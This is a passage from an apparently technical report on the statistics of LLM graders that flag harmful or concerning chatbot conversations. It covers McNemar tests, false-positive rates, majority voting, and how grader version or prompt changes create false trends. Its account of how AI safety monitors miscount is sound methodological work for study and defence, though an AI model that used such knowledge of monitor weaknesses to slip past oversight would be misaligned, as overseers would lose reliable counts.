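None of these statistics distinguishes Case A, where the count is stable, from Case B, where it doubles. They all measure scatter, which depends on the total number of disagreements, and both cases have 20. The change in the count is the number of transcripts flagged only the second time minus the number flagged only the first time, which is 0 in Case A and 20 in Case B. Dividing that change by the total number of transcripts gives the change in the flagged rate, which is 0.2 percentage points in Case B.

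Alpha has the same value in both cases because it pools all the labels, regardless of which grader gave them. Pooling is reasonable for repeated runs of one grader, where the order of the runs carries no information, but alpha is a poor choice for comparing an old grader with a new one, because the operator wants to know how the two differ.

Kappa can rise even when the disagreements between two raters become more lopsided. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe two tables in which a pair of raters agree on 60 of 100 items. In one table, the 40 disagreements split 15 to 25, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, they split 35 to 5, so one rater says "yes" twice as often as the other, and kappa is 0.26. An operator who chose a replacement grader by its kappa with the old one could end up with the grader that changed the count more.

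### Testing the balance

McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements lean further to one side than chance would explain. It uses only the discordant items, those whose label differs between the two gradings. Let b be the number flagged only the first time and c the number flagged only the second time. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

When two grading runs disagree on only a few items (a common rule is fewer than 25), an exact version of McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss.

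Run noise alone behaves like those coin tosses. If a grader flags a transcript with probability p, the chance that it flags the transcript on the first run but not the second is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Rerunning an unchanged grader therefore produces, on average, equal numbers of discordant items in each direction, however noisy the grader is. Replacing it with a grader that is more willing to flag produces more items flagged only on the second run than only on the first, on average.

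In Case A, b and c are both 10, so the statistic is 0 and there is no sign of a shift. In Case B, all 20 discordant items fall on one side. If each item were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of a result this lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. The new grader almost certainly flags this kind of material at a higher rate.

An operator should expect a less exact balance than the one in Case A. With 20 discordant items, run noise would typically make the two counts differ by 4 or 5, a sizeable fraction of 30.

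The operator needs the change in the count and its margin of error as well as the p-value, because the p-value does not measure the size of a shift. Suppose an old grader flags 10 transcripts, and a new one flags the same 10 and 5 more. The count has risen by half, but the exact test gives p = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. In a much larger comparison, the old grader flags 21,000 transcripts and the new one flags 21,100, with 1,000 flagged only by the old grader and 1,100 only by the new one. Here p is about 0.03, although the count has risen by less than half a percent.

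An unchanged total can also hide shifts between categories. If a new grader drops ten fraud cases and adds ten self-harm cases, the total stays the same but the self-harm series rises by ten. An operator who publishes separate series needs to test each one.

Running many tests risks false alarms, because roughly one in 20 will give a p-value below 0.05 even if nothing has changed. Holm's correction reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds. With ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 10, the next below 0.05 / 9, and so on. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) combines McNemar's test with Holm's correction to compare neighbouring models in two families, Qwen3 and MiniMax.

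### Steady graders that are wrong

Comparing repeated runs reveals only the grading errors that vary between runs. A grader that labelled every transcript "harmless" would agree with itself perfectly and miss every case of harm. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, also distinguish reliability from accuracy. They warn against fixing the random seed to obtain identical answers, because the operator then sees the same random draw every time.

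A grader can be highly consistent without being accurate. In experiments by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the 16 graders tested for consistency, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.977. But on JudgeBench, a collection of questions with objectively correct answers, Qwen's kappa with the correct labels was only 0.289, while Gemini's was 0.841. Qwen was consistent partly because it favoured answers in the same position on every run.

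*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between consistency and accuracy in two small models that scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores to 97.3 percent of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B to 92.3 percent, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen.

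The same gap appears in a task close to safety monitoring. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored language models' answers for misalignment three times at temperature 0. It gave 94 percent of the answers the same score all three times, and the intraclass correlation was 0.977. But alpha between Haiku and a second grader was only 0.627, just below the conventional minimum. None of these figures shows which grader was closer to the truth.

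Making a grader agree with itself more often may not make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier eliminated the variation between runs on SummaC by turning sampling off, but balanced accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than the average of single runs with sampling. They conclude that removing the variation hurts performance. Because the drops are no larger than the ordinary differences between runs, the safer conclusion is that perfect repeatability did not improve accuracy. Sunkavalli similarly found that averaging repeated scores made essay grades more stable but did not make them match human graders' scores, and describes the result as a sharper estimate of "a biased number".

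Low self-agreement proves that a grader makes errors, provided each item has one correct label. Whenever two runs disagree on an item, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If two runs disagree on 10 percent of transcripts, their average error rate is at least 5 percent. If they never disagree, the error rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent, and only a comparison with trusted labels can narrow that range.

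## When does grader error create a false trend?

A false trend appears when a grader's error rate changes, either because the grader has changed or because the material it grades has. If the error rate stays the same every month, the counts can still show whether harm is rising or falling. Counts also vary by chance from month to month, and repeated grading removes only part of that variation.

### Constant errors and changing errors

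Every flag falls on either a true case or a harmless item, so the flagged rate is the sum of two parts:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect. If the error rates are constant, the equation describes a straight line:

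flagged rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate

The false-positive rate is a floor, because the grader would flag that share of items even if none were harmful. The bracket is the slope, which statisticians call Youden's J. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that when the true rate changes, the flagged rate changes by J times that amount.

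Suppose the true rate is 0.2 percent, the grader's sensitivity is 80 percent and its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent. The flagged rate is then 0.26 percent. If the true rate doubles to 0.4 percent, the flagged rate rises to 0.42 percent, an increase of only 62 percent. The increase looks smaller because false positives add about 0.1 percentage points to both flagged rates. Without them, the flagged rate would also double, even though the grader misses a fifth of the cases.

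Constant error rates make a real change look smaller, but they don't create a trend where there is none. They also can't reverse a trend if the grader flags a larger share of true cases than of harmless items.

When the errors do change between two months, the change in the flagged rate is

(s₁ − f₁)(t₂ − t₁) + t₂(s₂ − s₁) + (1 − t₂)(f₂ − f₁)

where t is the true rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate, and the subscripts mark the month. Only the term containing t₂ − t₁ reflects a change in harm. The table applies the formula to some invented cases.

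| | True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Harm doubles | 0.4% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.42% |
| False positives triple | 0.2% | 80% | 0.3% | 0.46% |
| Sensitivity falls | 0.2% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| Harm halves, false positives double | 0.1% | 80% | 0.2% | 0.28% |

Tripling the false-positive rate raises the flagged rate by 77 percent, more than a real doubling of harm does. In the last row, harm has halved, but the flagged rate is 8 percent higher than at the start.

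### Why false positives dominate when harm is rare

The formula multiplies a change in sensitivity by the true rate, and a change in the false-positive rate by one minus the true rate. With a true rate of 0.2 percent, those weights are 0.002 and 0.998, so a one-point change in the false-positive rate moves the flagged rate 499 times as far as a one-point change in sensitivity.

Changes in sensitivity can also move the flagged rate only by a limited amount. If the false-positive rate stays at 0.1 percent, the flagged rate is 0.1 percent when the grader misses every true case and 0.3 percent when it catches them all. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent has about the same effect as going from missing every true case to catching them all.

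Such a change is easy to overlook because specificity falls only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent, and overall accuracy from 99.86 to 99.66 percent. On a test set with 1,000 harmless transcripts, the grader would wrongly flag about one before the change and three after it. About one time in five, it would wrongly flag no more than one even after the change. To see the difference reliably, an operator would need roughly 10,000 harmless transcripts, with about 10 expected false flags before the change and 30 after. A test set of mostly harmful examples gives a good estimate of sensitivity, which matters least here.

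Some real monitoring deals with even rarer events. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also said it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. If the true share is 0.01 percent and a grader catches every case, raising its false-positive rate from 0.01 to 0.02 percent increases the flagged share by half.

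When a behaviour is common, the two kinds of error matter about equally. If chatbots refuse 40 percent of a set of requests, a ten-point drop in the grader's sensitivity lowers the flagged rate by 4 points, and a ten-point rise in its false-positive rate raises the flagged rate by 6. A grader that starts to miss refusals can therefore lower the refusal count noticeably, while one that starts to miss rare harms can lower their count only slightly.

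When harms are rare, the count itself also tends to be too high. Lee and colleagues show that the flagged rate exceeds the true rate whenever the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − s). For the grader at the top of the table, this threshold is about 0.5 percent.

### How much a count moves by chance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a language model's benchmark scores into two parts. Data variance arises because another sample of questions would have been easier or harder, and prediction variance arises because the model answers the same question differently on different runs. The same division works for a monthly count of flags. Let pᵢ be the probability that the grader flags item i, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. For a single label,

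p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the ordinary binomial variance. On the right are the differences between items and the run noise.

The equation holds because a label can only be yes or no. If an operator picks a conversation at random and grades it once, the chance of a flag is p̄. Any yes-or-no outcome with that chance has variance p̄(1 − p̄), whether the uncertainty comes from the choice of conversation or from the grader's labeling. The usual margin of error for a count, based on the standard deviation √(N p̄(1 − p̄)) for N conversations, therefore already includes independent run noise, and adding a separate allowance would count that noise twice.

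Grading each conversation K times and averaging the labels divides only the run noise by K. The invented batch from earlier, with 10,000 conversations of which 200 were borderline, produces about 209 flags on average. If each month's batch is a new random sample of this kind, the count has the following variance.

| Gradings per conversation | Variance from items | Variance from run noise | Standard deviation of the count |
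|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143.7 | 60.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 143.7 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| Unlimited | 143.7 | 0 | 12.0 |

Grading each conversation five times costs five times as much and reduces the standard deviation from 6.8 to 6.0 percent of the count. Grading 50,000 different conversations once each would cost the same and reduce it to 3.1 percent. Repeat grading makes sense mainly when the operator has no more conversations to grade, or when the label on an individual conversation matters.

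Regrading a fixed archive is different because it involves no new sample. Suppose an archive of 10,000 transcripts contains 400 that the grader always flags, 100 borderline ones that it flags half the time, and 9,500 that it never flags. The count averages 450. Its standard deviation from run to run is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5, and all of that variation comes from the borderline transcripts.

Two runs of an unchanged grader on this archive differ with a standard deviation of only about 7 flags, so if a second grading returned 480 flags instead of 450, that would be strong evidence that the grader has changed. The binomial formula would give a standard deviation of 21 for this archive, which is far too large for checking the grader and would make the difference look like chance.

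Repeated grading is also more useful when two graders label the same items, because many of the differences between items cancel. Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models were tested on separate sets of that size, their scores would need to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing them problem by problem on the same set lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The noise here comes from models writing code, but the same arithmetic applies to noise from graders.

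In *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested how well noise between grading runs averages out. They had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 items per task ten times each on a scale from 0 to 1, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. A single item's score had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 across runs, depending on the quality being graded, but the 95 percent intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

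These widths are close to what independent noise would produce. For faithfulness to a source text, the standard deviation was 0.043 per item. With independent noise, the mean of 200 items would have a standard deviation of 0.043/√200, or about 0.003, which gives an interval about 0.012 wide. The reported width was 0.014. For the least stable quality, the same calculation gives 0.015, and the reported width was 0.021. The comparison is rough and assumes that the widths describe the spread of single runs. It also applies only to averaged scores. A count of items above a threshold depends on how many scores lie near that threshold, which the MÖVE intervals do not show.

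Dalerci and colleagues also compared three grading models on 200 samples for each quality. Scores for the same item varied two to four times as much between graders as between repeated runs of one grader. Much of this variation was systematic. On faithfulness, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest of the three scores to 90 percent of the samples, and its mean was 0.823, versus 0.898 for Mistral-Large-3.

### What majority votes change

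An operator who grades each item several times can average the labels or take the majority. Averaging leaves the expected count unchanged, but Wang notes that majority voting changes the mean.

An earlier example had 300 transcripts that each had a 0.2 probability of a flag and 100 that each had a 0.8 probability, so a single run flags 140 on average. A majority vote of three runs flags 10.4 percent of the first group and 89.6 percent of the second, or about 121 in total. The total falls to about 112 with five runs. A project that switched from single labels to five votes in June would report a 20 percent fall that month, although neither the grader nor the transcripts had changed. For a rare harm, voting will tend to lower the count, just as turning sampling off does.

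Voting corrects mistakes only when the grader makes them on some runs but not others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead graders. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 graders and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax ones. This correlation is the share of variance that comes from differences between items, which repeated votes can't reduce. The rest is run noise, about 3 to 6 percent of the variance for Qwen3 and about 30 percent for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3 percent of pairs with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

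Collecting labels on more items has the same limit. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of AI systems where human votes clearly favored one system, and measured how many verdicts a grader needed to pick the same one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on 8 pairs. But Claude Opus 5.5 failed to match the human choice on 8 pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. On those pairs, the grader either favored the other system or split its verdicts too evenly to pick a winner reliably. A majority vote of five different graders failed on 3 pairs, while the two best single graders failed on only 1 each.

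### Noise that a whole month shares

The binomial margin of error assumes that labeling errors are independent of each other. But some changes, such as an unannounced prompt edit or a new server configuration, affect every label in a month. Like drift, these changes cause errors that do not average out in a larger sample.

Suppose the false-positive rate averages 0.1 percent but varies between months with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. The true rate is 0.2 percent and the sensitivity is 80 percent, as before.

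| Conversations graded | Average flags | Binomial standard deviation | Shared standard deviation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 260 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| 10 million | 25,980 | 161 | 1,996 | 2,002 |

In the larger sample, the usual calculation would give a 95 percent margin of about 1.2 percent of the count, but the actual margin is about 15 percent. A 10 percent rise from one month to the next would therefore look like overwhelming evidence of a true increase, even though it is within the actual margin. Grading each conversation again in the same month would not help, because the repeated grades would share the same error.

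*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows this effect with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Three graders judged every comparison with each of five prompt wordings. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the correct value and checked how often an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval, based on one grader and one wording, contained it. The intervals contained the correct value reasonably often with 100 comparisons but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the result of a single combination.

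Messing also analysed safety labels, using 141 chatbot responses to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. The choice among three graders accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average rating. Disagreements that depended on the item or on the prompt wording added another 29 percent. Run noise contributed less than 0.5 percent, partly because the design averaged over thousands of labels, but Messing's projections also suggest that varying the graders and wordings helps more than repeating runs. Using three graders and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost of a single grading. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost.

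The 43.8 percent figure indicates how much the level of a safety count depends on the choice of grader. This dependence affects the trend only when the grader, or its strictness, changes partway through the series.

### A different mix of items

A flagged rate can also rise when the grader and the true rate both stay the same, because graders make more mistakes on some kinds of material than on others. Suppose a chatbot service's grader wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless ordinary conversations but 1 percent of harmless role-play, since fictional threats resemble real ones. For both kinds, the true rate is 0.2 percent and the grader's sensitivity is 80 percent.

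| | Ordinary | Role-play | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: share of traffic | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| June: share of traffic | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| January: flagged rate | 0.21% | 1.16% | 0.26% |
| June: flagged rate | 0.21% | 1.16% | 0.40% |

The overall flagged rate rises by 55 percent because users have taken up role-play. An anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the operator regrades periodically, would not reveal the problem, since the grader has not changed. If the operator tracked ordinary conversations and role-play separately, both rates would be flat. The operator could also keep a single series by weighting each month's two rates by their January shares of traffic. Both remedies require the operator to know which differences in traffic matter, and nobody may have thought to record role-play separately.

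When harm is rare, the flagged rate depends mostly on the mix of harmless material, which produces the false positives. If harmful conversations became harder to recognise, for instance because users hinted at self-harm instead of naming it, sensitivity would fall and the monitor would miss more real cases, but the flagged rate would drop only a little.

The flagged-rate formula still holds when the mix changes, but its error rates become averages that change with the mix. Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's error rates for a given true label stay the same across datasets. They base this on the common practice of using one grader and one prompt throughout, and note that features such as length and style may also influence the labels.

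Fiedler tested that assumption on exam questions, a task unrelated to safety. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning for each question. Mistral Large judged whether that reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the correct answer, and Fiedler checked its judgments against the answer key. Mistral accepted 20 percent of Qwen's wrong answers in engineering and 66 percent in law. In biology, it accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's.

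Differences of this size can reverse a comparison. Suppose a service had replaced Qwen with Gemma and used Mistral to count wrong answers in biology. The true share of wrong answers would have fallen from 28.2 to 23.4 percent, but Mistral's labels would have shown a rise from 17.4 to 30.1 percent. Biology was a severe case, because Mistral barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Mistral graded mathematics better, but its labels still put Gemma 4.6 points behind Qwen when Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate.

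A new version of the monitored chatbot can distort a trend even if the grader stays fixed, because the new answers may be longer, more cautious or otherwise unlike those on which people checked the grader. To check whether the grader's error rates have changed, an operator needs human labels on a sample of the new version's output. For a rare harm, that sample has to include thousands of harmless answers, since a shift of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate can produce most of an apparent doubling.

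## What happens to the numbers when the grading model or its prompt is replaced?

Replacing a grader with a newer version can change the results far more than rerunning the old one, even when the material and the prompt stay the same. The newer version may be stricter or more lenient. Rewording the prompt can also change the results more than a rerun does. Most of the experiments behind these findings graded research papers, proposals or school essays, but one used a standard safety benchmark.

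When the same grader scores two periods, its constant errors largely cancel in the comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that the grader need not be more capable than the model it monitors, as long as the operator applies it the same way in both periods. An operator who replaces the grader between periods can no longer rely on the errors to cancel.

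### Conference papers

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 commercial models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. Each model rated papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62 percent and Opus 5.5 voted to accept 10 percent. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 percent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The verdict changed from accept to reject for 95 papers between the Claude models and for 32 between the Gemini models, and no paper moved the other way in either comparison.

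Guo also ran each of these four models twice on a smaller sample of 24 papers. Between the two runs, one paper changed sides for each Opus version, three for Hydrogen and five for Flash. The Hydrogen changes (one up, two down) and Flash changes (two up, three down) partly cancelled out, so no rerun changed a total by more than one paper. On the same sample, switching versions moved 15 papers down for Opus and 17 for Gemini.

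Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31 percent of their reviews of the 24 papers. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 82 percent of the papers, Opus 4.7 to 46 percent, Opus 4.8 to 54 percent, Opus 5 to 17 percent and Opus 5.5 to 12 percent. Anthropic released all five versions between February and September 2026, so a project that always used the latest one would have reported a steep fall in quality with a brief recovery in the middle. Of eleven upgrades from one generation to the next, six lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 percentage points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less.

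The gap also depended on which papers were graded. It was 68 points between Opus 4.6 and 5.5 on the first sample, 44 on a second batch of 57 papers, and 14 on 21 papers from the previous year's conference. A shift measured on one archive may therefore be a poor estimate of the shift on this month's items.

Part of the change came from the critiques the models wrote before choosing a rating. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the critiques and asked another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to rate each paper from the critique alone. It gave a 3 or 4 to more than a third of the papers when it read the Opus 4.6 critiques, and to 1 percent when it read the Opus 5.5 critiques. Rewriting the critiques in neutral language narrowed the gap from 35 percentage points to 24. In their rewritten form, the median Opus 4.6 critique raised 12 weaknesses and the median Opus 5.5 critique raised 27. When GPT-6.1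 Sol checked these points against the papers, it found support in the text for 87 percent of those from Opus 4.6 and 83 percent of those from Opus 5.5.

Most of the extra weaknesses seem to have been real, according to another language model's assessment. A new safety grader could raise an incident count in the same way, by detecting true cases that the old one missed. The individual labels would be better, but the change of grader would still have caused the rise.

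### School essays

Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, which found large differences in strictness among 12 models, also included five version changes. Every grader scored the same 977 Brazilian school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed by 19 to 133 points from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points (13 percent of the scale) lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school authority that switched between these versions would have reported a decline in writing of 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even though the essays were the same.

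Random variation between runs has almost no effect on an average over 977 essays. In Sunkavalli's data, repeated scores for one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is only 43/√977, or about 1.4 points. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved the average by at most 9 points for any of the 11 graders tested.

Comparing old and new scores on 20 essays would have revealed each of four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. A later section covers monitoring with anchor sets, which is based on paired checks like these.

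Repeated grading made the scores steadier but no more accurate, so it would not have solved the problem. The best model had a smaller error than a second trained human on only one of four sets of English essays.

All of these models ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, so its serving software could have caused some of the shifts.

### Research proposals

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) ruled out hidden server changes by downloading three pairs of open-weight models and using the same files throughout. The models scored 348 machine learning research proposals, 48 in a test set and 300 in a larger pool. The project used 14,882 grading calls, including some to hosted models.

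Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation on both the test set and the pool. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the test set but only 0.11 stricter on the pool, where the 95 percent interval included zero. The average difference on the pool was small because Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. An operator therefore could not correct its scores by adding or subtracting a constant.

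Mistral Small 3.2 was more lenient than version 3.1 on average, but the average is misleading because version 3.2 gave 93 percent of the pool the same score. The model still discussed each proposal's details in its written justifications, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Someone who read a few justifications would probably not have noticed that the scores no longer distinguished good proposals from bad. The same model did not have this problem on 48 code reviews.

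If a funder had selected the top 30 percent of proposals, switching Mistral versions would have changed 59 percent of the selection. Rerunning the same version would have changed about 45 percent (59 minus the 14 percentage points added by the switch), because choosing among nearly identical scores is close to arbitrary. Switching versions added 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether the newer models disagreed because they knew more about the research. They gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same lists of facts about each proposal, but this barely narrowed the gap. The data ruled out an effect as large as 0.14 standard deviations. Another model had extracted the lists, and facts compiled by experts might have narrowed the gap more.

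### Newer is not reliably stricter

The table lists twelve changes of grader from the three studies. It includes only the two comparisons from Guo's study that used randomly drawn papers. "Stricter" here means lower scores or fewer votes to accept.

| Old grader → new grader | Material | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 5.5 | Papers | Stricter, 52 percentage points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → 4 Hydrogen | Papers | Stricter, 53 percentage points |
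| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | Essays | More lenient, 45 of 1,000 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | Essays | Stricter, 133 of 1,000 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | Essays | Stricter, 19 of 1,000 points |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | Essays | More lenient, 125 of 1,000 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | Essays | Stricter, 71 of 1,000 points |
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Proposals | More lenient, 0.33 standard deviations |
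| Gemma 3 → 4 | Proposals | Unclear |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Proposals | More lenient on average, 0.45 standard deviations |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Proposals | Stricter, 0.73 standard deviations |
| DeepSeek flash → pro | Proposals | More lenient, 0.42 standard deviations |

Of these twelve, six made the grader stricter, five made it more lenient, and one was unclear. The DeepSeek change switched to a different tier of model rather than a new version. Within the Sonnet line, one upgrade raised essay scores and the next lowered them.

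Some upgrades may change very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring releases of MiniMax, and none of nine tests showed a significant difference. But in those tests, the grader chose the better of two answers. A new version that lowered both scores equally would still choose the same answer, so this kind of comparison can miss a change in strictness that would alter a count.

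Shifts of the sizes in the table could greatly change counts of rare harm. Suppose a safety grader's scores follow a bell curve and 1 percent of conversations exceed the threshold for a flag. If a new version raises every score by 0.33 standard deviations, 2.3 percent exceed it, and the count more than doubles. If 30 percent had exceeded the threshold before the change, the new share would be about 42 percent, an increase of only two-fifths. Real safety scores often cluster at the bottom of the scale, so the exact figures would differ, but a small shift generally changes the count of a rare event by a larger proportion than the count of a common one.

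The directions in the table do not show how the same models would behave as safety graders. A version that is harsh on weak research could flag more dark jokes, or it could be better at recognising them as jokes. Even a severe failure may be confined to one task, as with the Mistral result on code reviews.

### Small changes to the prompt

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared reruns, prompt edits and different models on the same 90 items. The main grader, GPT-4.1, read later astronomy papers and decided whether they had answered a research question, partly addressed it, posed it again without answering it, or ignored it. A separate label recorded whether the question's premise had held up. The table gives the kappa between each regrading and the original labels.

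| Change to the grader | Fate of the question | Fate of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| None (two reruns) | 0.95 and 0.91 | 0.92 and 0.90 |
| Prompt reworded with the same meaning | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Label names replaced by neutral codes | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The neutral codes replaced the label names, so "answered" became "L1", but kept the definitions word for word. GPT-4.1 then never used the code for questions that researchers had posed again without answering. Its earlier labels must have depended partly on what the names suggested. Renaming a category in a safety rubric from "concerning" to "harmful" could therefore change its count even if the definition stayed the same.

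The totals also differed greatly between models, which kappa does not measure. GPT-4.1 labelled 25 of the 90 questions as answered, while the other two models used that label only 2 and 4 times. Mao's categories were unusually hard to apply, since two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.17 with each other. Changes in wording would probably matter less with a clearer rubric.

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, reports a more extreme case. ChatGPT used three versions of a grading prompt to grade the same eight saved outputs from Gemini. Under the original prompt, all eight outputs failed a formatting requirement and the average score was 0 out of 10. None failed under either revised prompt, and the averages were 8 and 10. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but the paper's advice against pooling results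 from different grader versions is sensible even where the changes are smaller.

Prompt edits had less effect than version changes in Guo's study. Guo deleted a sentence that told the models not to inflate or deflate scores, replaced it with a statement that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers, and separately changed the standing instructions around the prompt. These edits moved any one model's accept share by at most 25 points, while the gap between old and new versions stayed at 43 to 79 points. Stating the acceptance rate widened the Opus gap, because Opus 4.6 rose to 92 percent and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12.

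*Who Drifted*, which develops alarms based on anchor sets, tests them against both a switch to a smaller model and a stricter scoring prompt.

### Harmful answers on a safety benchmark

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) applied 12 grading prompts to the same answers from six chatbots. The chatbots had answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models help with harmful tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers at temperature 0, producing 28,812 labels. Every grading prompt defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful behaviour.

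Zhang wrote 12 grading prompts. Half asked the grader to examine each claim separately, and half asked for an overall judgement. Within each half, only some prompts gave the grader the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers labelled harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across the 12 prompts. Changing only the wording within one combination moved the share by as much as 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1, whose answers were rarely labelled harmful under any prompt, the share varied by only 2.1 points across all 12.

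Run-to-run noise is far too small to explain the DeepSeek result. Even if 40 of the 400 answers were so ambiguous that the grader labelled them at random, the total would vary with a standard deviation of about 3 answers, or 0.8 percentage points, whereas a change of 20 points means about 80 answers.

The three wordings gave harmful rates of 11.0, 8.4 and 17.0 percent, averaged over the six chatbots and four combinations. Zhang notes that the strictest wording used the title "seasoned content safety specialist" for the expert, while another used "senior AI safety evaluator". The job title cannot fully explain the difference, because the same set of wordings was also the strictest in the prompts that assigned no role.

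Most of the variation probably came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. Across all six chatbots, their harmful rate moved by up to 39.6 points, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The rate moved by 3.5 points for cybercrime requests and by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, which is still large relative to the latter's average harmful rate of 5.5 percent. Harassment requests had a rate of zero under every prompt.

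A second experiment divided the 12 prompts among three grading models. GLM-5 received the four strictest prompts and labelled 14.2 percent of answers harmful, against 8.6 percent for MiniMax M2 and 7.9 percent for Sonnet. Its higher rate therefore can't be attributed to the model alone, and comparing each model with Sonnet on the same prompts gives a different result.

| Prompts | Sonnet 4.6 | Replacement grader |
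|---|---|---|
| The four strictest prompts | 17.0% | GLM-5: 14.2% |
| Four of the overall-judgement prompts | 11.6% | MiniMax M2: 8.6% |

Replacing Sonnet with GLM-5 would have lowered the harmful rate by about a sixth, and replacing it with MiniMax M2 would have lowered it by about a quarter. Changing Sonnet's prompt from the mildest wording to the strictest would have doubled the rate. The prompt mattered more than the model in this safety test, unlike in Guo's peer reviews. The experiment covers only three graders, all from different companies, so it does not show how much a version upgrade typically changes safety labels. Zhang also has no human labels to show which setting was most accurate.

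### Pinned versions and unannounced changes

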